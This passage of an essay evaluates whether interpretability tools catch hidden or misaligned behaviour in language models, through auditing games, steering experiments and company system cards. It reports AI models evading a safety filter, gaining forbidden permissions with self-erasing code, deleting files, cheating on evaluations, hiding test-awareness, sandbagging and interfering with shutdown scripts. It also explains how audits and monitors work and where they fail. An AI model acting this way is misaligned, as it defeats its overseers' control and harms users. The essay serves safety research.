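| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue instead of a conversation, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Without the helper, the techniques were no better than chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

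White-box tools helped on only one of the four kinds of model, the kind where the team had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. On those models, chat alone succeeded 40.2% of the time and the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%. Four of the tools averaged about 51%, but honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. On models that had learned the behaviour from sample conversations and had the same weaker training, white-box tools made almost no difference (about 34% either way). On models with the stronger training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat.

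Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Their one clear success was with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one run of 16 using chat alone and in eight when it also had the autoencoder, because features about governance and regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. But with each of two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 runs of 16. On the largest test so far, then, sparse autoencoders did worse than the best alternative, which counts against the discovery defence.

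The agent may be partly to blame. One model cheats on programming tasks by writing code that handles only the test cases. The autoencoder gave the agent a good clue by finding features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A better agent might close it, but agents also misread clues from black-box tools, so the autoencoder's results would not necessarily improve relative to theirs.

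Better engineering has also improved honesty steering, another white-box tool. It failed in *AuditBench*, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that with a new honesty direction, applied more carefully, the agent found between 83% and 91% of the behaviours planted with documents, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Text completion with a helper had scored 83% and 87% on the same two groups of models, so the best white-box tool now roughly equals the best black-box tool on them. The comparison excludes the models that learned from conversations, on which nearly every tool had struggled.

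A failed audit may also mean there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's models, with ordinary Qwen 3 14B as the control. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control. Only seven models met these preregistered conditions.

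### Secrets, and models that answer questions about activations

In a simpler kind of game, the auditor guesses a single fact. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word that the model hints at but never says, an encoded instruction that it follows without admitting it, and the user's gender. They measured how often a small language model could guess the secret with help from various tools.

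One of the tools, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to a vector from a middle layer to see which words the model would favour if it stopped there. On ordinary prompts, both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders generally improved the guesses. As a control, the researchers ran the same tools on the original model, before it had learned the secret. This helped only with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. Most of the clues therefore came from the secret and not from the text of the prompt.

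Prefilling the model's answer, a black-box method, revealed the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time when the auditor asked for the secret directly. White-box tools did better than the transcript alone on those two tasks, but far worse than prefilling. Almost no method revealed the secret word, perhaps because a model can refuse to answer without representing the word internally.

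Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried the same tasks with a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher writes a question such as "What is the secret word?" and puts placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, the method adds a vector v from the target model to the oracle's own vector h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The fraction v / ‖v‖ has the same direction as v but length 1, and multiplying it by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the method adds (6, 8). This scaling lets the oracle process vectors of very different sizes. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about hidden instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after a passage from the activations alone.

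The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets. But it is often wrong, and it gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle could also succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that, as any reader could. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this by training models on facts about 100 invented people and then giving them only a person's name. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time when asked for details such as the person's favourite food, compared with 5% for an untrained one. The oracles must therefore be reading something besides the prompt, though not very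 well.

The same question arises for natural language autoencoders. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of essay writers from nine language backgrounds. Qwen usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay, so it had picked up clues that it could not report. Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen when both read only the essays. To audit a small model, it may therefore be simpler to have a stronger model read the text, but the strongest model available has no stronger model to audit it.

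Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make the descriptions less useful. All their scores rose steeply in the first 100 rounds. After that, descriptions of how the model had solved a maths problem got worse while the reconstructions of the activations kept improving. Developers of sparse autoencoders had met a similar problem when they judged dictionaries by reconstruction. Briefly rewarding true statements at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but using this reward for longer made them vague.

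None of this is clearly a success for the programme's hard core. Karvonen and colleagues concede that an oracle answers questions without exposing any mechanism, and call it "black-box interpretability". Like natural language autoencoders, oracles are white-box tools that do not depend on features or circuits. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders have a better claim to belong to the programme, but in these games they have mostly done worse than methods that use only text.

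### When some of the models are innocent

Every *AuditBench* model has something hidden, and an agent that lists ten suspicions isn't penalized for the nine that are wrong. Cywiński's auditors even knew what kind of secret to look for. A real investigator doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

The game is more realistic when some of the models have nothing to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of this kind, run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which some models hid their abilities during tests. The investigators lost, classifying one model of five correctly at first and two of five after they could retrain the models. Linear probes gave some useful signals but also false alarms.

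In a later test, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three models that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two innocent ones. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher who normally audits Anthropic's new models had two hours to judge the results. He identified all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each innocent model less than 50%. The automated tester's own reports and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

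The auditors in this game relied on the models' behaviour, so the game shows that an audit can work without interpretability. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, and some stated their aim in their written reasoning. White-box tools should matter most when a model behaves well throughout the audit, and this game did not test that case.

Together, these two games had ten models, counting only the harder of the Institute's two sets. That is far too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Even a low rate would matter, because false alarms easily outnumber real cases when hidden aims are rare.

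### Planted and natural goals

A goal that researchers add in a short extra round of training may be much easier to find than one that develops during the main training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this with 33 models with planted goals. They ran each model and the version from before the extra training on text unrelated to that training, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference contained readable traces of what the extra training had been about. An agent that used these traces identified the training objective far better than agents limited to black-box methods. Minder and colleagues concluded that the signals are artificially strong, and that ordinary training on varied data would leave weaker and more scattered ones.

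Cywiński and colleagues saw the effect in their own results. In an earlier draft, they trained two of their three kinds of model only on data related to the secret, and the white-box tools did unrealistically well. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the tools became less effective.

The most damaging evidence comes from tests of behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested claims that a particular detail in a prompt causes a model to respond in a certain way. A predictor first said whether editing the detail would change the response, and the researchers then made the edit to check. Three activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, did not help a predictor that could already read the transcript. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings, with no improvement.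 The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in games with narrowly trained models. In this test, the tools' output usually mentioned both the detail and the behaviour but hardly ever linked them. For the claims that proved true, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data, provided the model keeps its planted goal. This weakens the artificial signal that planting the goal leaves, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that some models trained on such mixtures became worse at conversation and reasoned in a noticeably different style from the original model.

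They propose checking every planted model for three things: whether it shows the planted behaviour, whether it is still as capable as the original, and whether its reasoning and activations still look normal. To help a model pass, they blend its weights with the original's:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

With q = 1 the model keeps all of its new training, and with q = 0.5 every weight moves halfway back to where it was before that training. The researcher looks for a value of q that keeps the planted behaviour and repairs most of the damage.

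Their results also complicate the objection, because a more natural model is not always harder to read. When they retrained 80 small models with a gentler method, the logit lens became better at finding the hidden rule, most of all in the models that had regained the most general ability. Among 19 other models, its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. Crude training can therefore make a goal harder for a tool to find, as well as easier. These models had only one or two billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for large ones. Taylor and colleagues add that a model deliberately trained to deceive investigators may be harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident.

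If the bias can go in either direction, researchers can't correct for it by discounting every success rate by a fixed amount. Comparing tools on the same planted models avoids part of the problem because every tool has the same target, but artificial traces in the activations still help white-box tools more than black-box ones. If a white-box tool does better only on models with such traces, it may not do better on others. The result is more convincing when black-box tools do better despite the traces, as they did on *AuditBench*'s document-trained models.

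The test on unplanted behaviour is also limited, because it was about why models gave particular answers, and a good reader can often work that out from the conversation. A model that conceals a goal would leave fewer clues in its text, so activations might be more useful there. A blinded test on a concealed goal that arose without being planted would be better evidence than any of these games, but researchers would first have to find such a goal and confirm it by other means.

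## Use on models in commercial service

Commercial models, unlike those in auditing games, have no known answer to check findings against, but we can still ask whether interpretability changed what a company concluded about a model or did with it. Potts applied this test in August 2025 to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely flattering. People noticed the flattery in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). As far as the public knew, researchers had not traced the fault to a circuit or found a warning of it in the activations. Potts wrote that a meaningful role for interpretability here would have convinced him that it could serve safety, but he had no success story to point to.

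He also considered what he would do if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. In the near term, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave. He would fund interpretability as a long-term investment, for when such tests began to fail. They can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, a problem Anthropic encountered within two months.

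### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11%. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the scenario looked like a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get the same score as one that always behaves well.

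The simplest remedy is to throw out the answers that mention testing. That would leave fewer than 20 of the 100, and even if the model misbehaved in none of 20 answers, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 14% (at the 95% confidence level). This remedy would also miss any suspicion that the model did not state. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to reduce the suspicion itself and see what the model then did.

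To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Several of the features whose activity increased most on the test scenarios had labels related to fakery, such as "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". For the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured these features only on the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the model's own remarks about testing cannot explain the increase.

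They then collected 14 directions that might represent the suspicion, ten of which were sparse autoencoder features. They made the other four from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting one prompt's last-token activations from the other's. For example, subtracting (1, 2, 3) from (5, 2, 3) leaves (4, 0, 0), because what the two prompts have in common cancels out. Finally, they reran the scenarios, each time steering the model away from one direction at every token.

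Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. With some, it also began to misbehave, mostly in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at worst in 8% or 9%. Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This produced no misbehaviour in roughly 1,000 runs. This is a good control for the sparse autoencoder features but a weaker one for the four contrast directions, because the researchers did not match their strengths.

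The figure of 8% or 9% is the highest of 14 results, at steering strengths the researchers had tuned to produce visible effects, so it is a bad case found by searching, not an estimate of how often the released model misbehaves. Results differed on the other tests. In scenarios that tempted the models to sabotage research, Sonnet 4 did so more than 40% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did so without steering and did so only a few per cent of the time with it. In scenarios about financial crime, steering produced no misbehaviour. Awareness of being tested could therefore account for most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the first test, but very little of the improvement on research sabotage. This difference would not have been visible in the unsteered scores, because Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on all three tests.

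The researchers wanted to know whether the model would behave worse if it were less suspicious that it was being tested. A simple direction was enough for this, because they could reduce the suspicion without knowing how the model computes it. They used the model's own remarks to check whether the steering had worked. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't yet understand the mechanism, and suggests that recognising a test may just remind the model of its principles.

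There are two main doubts about this experiment. A direction for "test" might also contain some of the model's sense of right and wrong, in which case subtracting it would cause misbehaviour by weakening that sense. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such an act. To see whether the features matter without steering, the researchers examined 1,000 ordinary answers from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that did not mention testing, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Steering shows that these directions can affect behaviour, but there is much less evidence that they explain the model's ordinary choices.

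The audit still passes part of Potts's test, because it changed how far a perfect score could be trusted. It was not what first revealed the problem, since the model had already written out its suspicions in plain English, and it did not stop the release. On the narrow reading of the field, the credit goes to the sparse autoencoder, which picked out features that had grown during training without anyone having to name them first. The contrast directions count only on the broad reading. In a further experiment with longer conversations, two directions stood out for causing several kinds of bad behaviour, and one was the "fictional" contrast, which takes two sentences to make. The study gives little reason to think that the audit would have failed without the sparse autoencoder.

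### Later models and unspoken suspicion

Anthropic continued to use these methods in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, where it used feature activations to follow up cases in which the model had deceived by omission. In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 added activation oracles and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating the model. The company found more misbehaviour than before in some areas, including a better ability to conceal sabotage, but nothing that affected its decision to release the model.

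Steering Opus 4.6 against awareness of tests gave a weaker result than it had with Sonnet 4.5. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to obey harmful system prompts, and little else changed. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspicion may be part of how it recognises a harmful request, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real one. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to test. He also notes that steering reduced what the model said about being tested but, on at least some measures, did much less to reduce its unspoken awareness. If so, a steered model may still suspect a test without saying so, which makes good behaviour under steering less reassuring.

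Anthropic tried to measure directly how often Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, was aware of being tested without saying so. Its researchers applied an activation verbalizer, which describes an activation vector in sentences much as a natural language autoencoder does, at the start of each of the model's turns. A second model then judged whether the description mentioned being tested. After the researchers removed scenarios that were obviously tests, 83.0% of turns showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, which the model mostly did not mention in its text. Rates of awareness were especially high in scenarios where the model faced being shut down.

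Here the internals added information that a reader of the transcripts would mostly have missed. It is harder to say how far to trust the numbers, because nobody independently knows what the model suspected. Descriptions of this sort also did badly in the earlier test on behaviour that nobody had planted. The ambiguous turns alone could more than double the total, to 17%.

Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find unknown security flaws in nearly all major software. Anthropic based this decision, the most striking release decision of the period, on a capability that testers can establish without examining any activations.

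### Explaining incidents at Anthropic

Mythos Preview also broke rules while Anthropic staff were using or testing it, which gave the interpretability researchers real misconduct to explain. The table compares what a reader could see in four of the transcripts with what researchers learned by examining the model's internals. The last two transcripts come from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic had not seen such cover-ups in the final version.

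| Incident | Visible in the transcript | Added by the internals |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a running program's memory for passwords and keys it had no right to | Repeated attempts with increasingly aggressive tools | Signs that the model represented the actions as risky, and features for persisting after failure |
| Planning a way round a safety filter that had blocked a dangerous setting | The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a workaround | Features for evasion and secrecy, which the text never mentioned, but also descriptions of the workaround as legitimate |
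| Gaining forbidden permissions with code that then erased itself | The word "sneaky", and a comment giving a harmless reason for the erasure | Features for strategic manipulation, and the description "cleanup to avoid detection" |
| Using an answer it had been told not to look up | Reasoning about how to avoid making the answer look suspiciously exact | No worrying features during the search that exposed the answer, then strong ones for cheating and avoiding suspicion |

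In every case, a careful reader could have seen from the transcript that something was wrong. The model's internals added evidence about intent. This evidence matters most for the self-erasing code, because the model had left an innocent explanation that a reader might have accepted. In the fourth case, low activity in the features suggests that the model found the answer by accident and only then decided to hide it, which would affect how a developer tries to fix the problem.

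Evidence about intent is also the hardest kind to check. When the model worked round the filter, its features suggested secrecy, but the written descriptions suggested that it saw nothing wrong in what it was doing. To reconcile the two, Anthropic proposes that the features track the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. This may be right, but it is an after-the-fact accommodation in Lakatos's sense unless someone uses it to predict what the features will do in a new case.

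A study of destructive commands in the same system card comes closer to explaining a mechanism. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had done damage, for example by deleting files without being asked or changing a live database when the user only wanted a diagnosis. They cut each transcript off just before the damage and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue it many times. The model did less damage when it thought first. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it think less and destroy more, while steering it towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

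The researchers had not expected calm to be dangerous, but they also found the same pattern in unsteered transcripts. On average, positive emotion directions were more active, and negative ones less active, before a destructive command than before a harmless pause for thought. This is a success on the narrow reading, because the researchers identified internal causes, tested them by intervention and found them at work in ordinary behaviour. The practical lesson is that the model should deliberate before doing something irreversible, which they could have learned just by resampling the transcripts.

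In the card's account of the password incident, turning down a feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search because the idea no longer came up, and turning it up also stopped the search because the model recognised the danger and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it. Researchers therefore cannot predict from a feature's label whether steering will increase or reduce a behaviour, and a test at one strength can give the wrong answer. The Sonnet 4.5 audit used one strength for each type of direction in each experiment, so the lack of effect from some directions is weak evidence of good behaviour.

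Anthropic also investigated how training had produced the misconduct. Comparing the model before and after its later training showed that cheating on tasks and excessive eagerness had increased most, but the researchers struggled to trace this to particular internal representations. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise in its activation did not always mean the same thing. In some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the misconduct, which turned up examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. Access to the training data had also strongly affected the results of Anthropic's auditing games.

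Anthropic makes a more definite claim about intent for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, reporting that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. It also reports that the model's written reasoning has become denser and harder to follow, which adds to Lindsey's worry that methods limited to text will detect less.

### Gemini and the shutdown script

Sometimes a transcript and a well-chosen change to the prompt are enough. In 2025 researchers gave AI models a series of tasks and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models interfered with the shutdown script. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a roundup of new papers, reports that some disabled such scripts 89% of the time. One alarming interpretation was that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

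Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers investigated the same behaviour in Gemini, the company's main language model. They first read its reasoning, in which Gemini treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its assigned tasks. This suggested that the instructions were ambiguous about which took priority. When the researchers reworded the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the tasks, Gemini stopped resisting.

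Like a good circuit experiment, this investigation tested a hypothesis with an intervention whose result could have gone the other way. A model with a survival drive should have resisted the clearer instruction too. The hypothesis came from the model's written reasoning, which may be inaccurate, but the test did not depend on believing that reasoning. Experts in mechanistic interpretability carried out the investigation, but none of it counts as mechanistic interpretability on either reading. The result removed the main reason for thinking that Gemini had a survival drive in this situation, though it does not show that Gemini would accept a shutdown in every situation.

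Rewording the prompt would not explain everything in the incidents at Anthropic. The model that hid its use of the leaked answer had already been told not to read those records, so an unclear instruction was not the problem. Still, rewording takes minutes, and any claim that activations were needed to explain misconduct is stronger if researchers have tried rewording the prompt first.

### The Jacobian lens

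Reading a model's reasoning works only for what the model writes down. In July 2026, alongside a paper for specialists, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a tool for reading concepts that the model represents but may not mention. The Jacobian lens is a refinement of the logit lens, which assumes that a middle layer stores concepts in the same way as the last one. This is often false. The newer tool corrects for the difference with

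scores = U norm(J h)

where h is the residual stream at the middle layer and J is a table (the Jacobian) of how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in h changes slightly. The function norm is the model's usual rescaling, and U converts the result into a score for every token. Researchers calculate J at a large number of positions in many texts and take the average.

As a simplified example, suppose a middle layer stores "Texas" in the first of two numbers, so that h is (3, 0), and later layers move it to the second. Multiplying h by J then gives (0, 3). If U takes the score for "Texas" from the second number, and we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0 and the Jacobian lens gives it 3. With the Jacobian lens, the researcher can therefore see the word at the middle layer, even if the model never writes it.

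The paper makes the larger claim that these readable concepts form something like a global workspace, neuroscience's term for the small part of brain activity that a person can report and reason with. In one experiment, described in Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an intervention left a model able to process Spanish automatically but disrupted its ability to report that the language was Spanish or to use this fact in flexible reasoning. This is a more demanding test than checking that the words on the list look sensible, because it separates automatic processing of information from reporting it and reasoning with it.

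Outsiders have checked some of this. In a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. Another attempt, *J-Lens*, failed on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that may lack the structure newer ones have. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, concludes that the lens is finding something significant and that the workspace hypothesis led to useful predictions about it, but warns against reading too much into explanations that came after the results.

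The averaging is a weakness because a single table has to represent computations that differ from one token to the next. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute mostly noise. They sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, calculated a separate table for each cluster, and learned how much weight to give each table, which in practice meant discarding the bad clusters. The improved lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, and they released it with code and a public demonstration. It can still only show concepts as tokens, so a hidden aim that takes a sentence to describe would appear at best as a few suggestive words.

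The lens, used as a tool for reading a model's thoughts, counts as mechanistic interpretability only if the term is defined broadly, and the same is true of natural language autoencoders. The workspace experiments have a better claim to meet the narrow definition, because they test a hypothesis about how the model uses what it represents. They are a scientific result, and it would be a separate achievement if the lens changed an audit's verdict.

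### Probes as monitors

A company that finds a warning sign in one transcript will want to search millions of others for it. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how Anthropic does this with sparse autoencoders. Researchers identify the features that matter in the worrying transcript, then use them as probes on other transcripts. The number of activations makes this difficult. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations, most of which concern syntax or particular words.

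Their solution is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder, which in this example would leave 100 activations. They asked a small Qwen model for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95. The ordinary features that fired most strongly concerned digits and arithmetic, whereas the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged ones and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often preserve exact words. Averaged features are therefore better suited to summarising a turn than to finding one suspicious phrase in it.

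Goodfire has built monitors for reward hacking, partly in response to a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without being caught. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this kind of cheating and that probes detect it in real time. Probes suit this job because the model has already computed the activations, so a monitor only has to multiply and add. Such monitors count as mechanistic interpretability only on the broad reading. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so an independent comparison with a monitor that reads the agents' text would be more persuasive.

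### Goodfire at OpenAI and the problem of outside checks

OpenAI took an interest in such tools after the break-in. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The talks show that OpenAI wanted explanations it did not have, but not that interpretability supplied any.

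Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced models. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers to use in making the models safer, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

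Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the comparison with Apollo supports him. Apollo will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the overall pilot as much more restrictive.

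Some access is still an improvement. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Interpretability is restricted in the same way, because an outsider would need the model's weights and an early version for comparison to repeat the Sonnet 4.5 audit, and Anthropic publishes neither.

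Most of the evidence from commercial models therefore comes from companies reporting on their own products. They choose which incidents to describe, which directions to try and how strongly to steer. Anthropic has published results unfavourable to its methods, including the failed attempt to trace misconduct through training, which makes its other reports more believable. But case studies cannot show how often the tools give misleading results, because companies are much less likely to write up investigations that led nowhere. Goodfire's work at OpenAI would help show this if the company reported on every training run it examined, including those in which its tools found nothing or raised a false alarm.

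## Scored forecasts and researchers' changes of course

Unlike a company choosing which of its investigations to describe, someone who publishes a forecast can't choose how it turns out. On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher and a persistent critic of interpretability work, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do, with a probability for each. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, appeared on 21 May and described the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Casper (2024) scored the predictions the same day in *EIS XIII*.

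### Ten predictions about one paper

| | What Anthropic would do | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Turn hand-picked features up or down and observe the effect | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
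| 4 | Fine-tune a model through its features and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 5 | Show that a model loses unforeseen abilities when it runs through the autoencoder | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6 | Find and remove a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data contained | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7 | Find and fix a new fault that those data did not contain | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
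| 8 | Detect abnormal inputs from their high reconstruction error | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| 9 | Train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 10 | Make arbitrary edits to a model, not ones suggested by its features | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The last column is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average of the ten, called the Brier score, is 0.022. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

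The score is excellent, but the questions were easy. Casper had pointed out in advance that earlier papers had already done the first three things. Anyone who predicted that Anthropic would repeat those three and do nothing else on the list would have scored a perfect 0. The result is therefore better evidence about the research than about Casper's skill. Ten forecasts are also too few to test calibration properly. The seven low probabilities add up to 1, so Casper expected about one of those things to happen, and none did. If the seven were independent, these probabilities would make that outcome happen about a third of the time.

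Casper also scored the paper, adding 1 − p for each thing Anthropic did and subtracting p for each thing it didn't do. Three successes against an expected 3.74 gave −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed, but the shortfall is less than one success and could easily be due to chance. The score also depends on a judgement about the sixth prediction. Anthropic had found features related to safety, which Casper counted towards the third prediction but not the sixth, because nobody had shown that the method could compete with alternatives. If the sixth had counted as a success, the paper would have scored +0.26 and Casper's Brier score would have risen to 0.072.

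Seven of the ten predictions concerned practical uses that nobody had yet shown to be competitive. None covered the paper's most surprising scientific result, that a feature learned from text also responded to photographs. The forecasts are therefore much stronger evidence about practical benefits than about scientific progress.

A play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, extended the question to the whole field. It counted public results from anyone, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet, up to 26 May 2025. The market resolved No on 2 June 2025, after its creator said he presumed the answer was No and invited objections.

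This outcome is weak evidence because the threshold was so high. Three things had already been done, so a Yes required five of the remaining seven. Casper's probabilities, again treated as independent, gave a single paper less than a one in a thousand chance of achieving five. A whole field with a year had better odds, but the market would have resolved No whether researchers achieved none of the seven or four of them. A market on the sixth prediction alone would have been more useful. The closest result was probably the one on regular expressions that Kantamneni and colleagues listed, but even this was only a practice case, because regular expressions are harmless.

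### The charge of safety washing

Casper praised the paper's experiments but had begun to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability research was "safety washing", meaning work presented as safety research to win credit with the press, the public and governments. Anthropic said safety motivated the research. Its researchers knew that critics had spent years asking for practical tests against other methods, yet they had again published hand-picked demonstrations. Casper also blamed the company's publicity for some policymakers believing that researchers had solved interpretability.

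Readers objected most to the last point. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament and President Biden that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Several commenters replied that Anthropic had never said so, and one thought the firm was lying. Two people involved with the letters later admitted the claim was false. Casper called the objections basically fair, but still thought that sweeping statements, such as the claim that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models", had contributed to the misconception.

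Another reader asked why steering with features didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had chosen what to steer by looking at which features they had found. A fair test would fix a list of edits in advance and compare the features with other ways of making them. Eight months later, AxBench did something close to this, and sparse autoencoders steered far worse than the alternatives. Casper's criticism was therefore a good guide to the method's practical value.

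One commenter found that some of the passages that only weakly activated a feature for dangerous AI were plainly about dangerous AI, including one about machines destroying all technology but their own. This matters for monitoring because an alarm needs a threshold, and if weak activations can be fully on topic, any threshold above zero will miss some of them.

Others defended the paper, arguing that only a company with a large model could test whether the method worked at that scale. One of them said they would agree more with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing the robustness of its approach. In that year Anthropic ran its first blinded auditing game, but most of the comparisons with simpler methods came from other groups, so the condition was about half met.

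None of this establishes anyone's motive, because researchers absorbed in the science would have published the same striking demonstrations in 2024 as researchers who wanted publicity. Anthropic has since used these methods in audits of its commercial models and has reported failures, which is better evidence about motive because it would make little sense if the work were only for show. The milder complaint, that in May 2024 the company was promoting research for benefits it had not demonstrated, was correct.

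### DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

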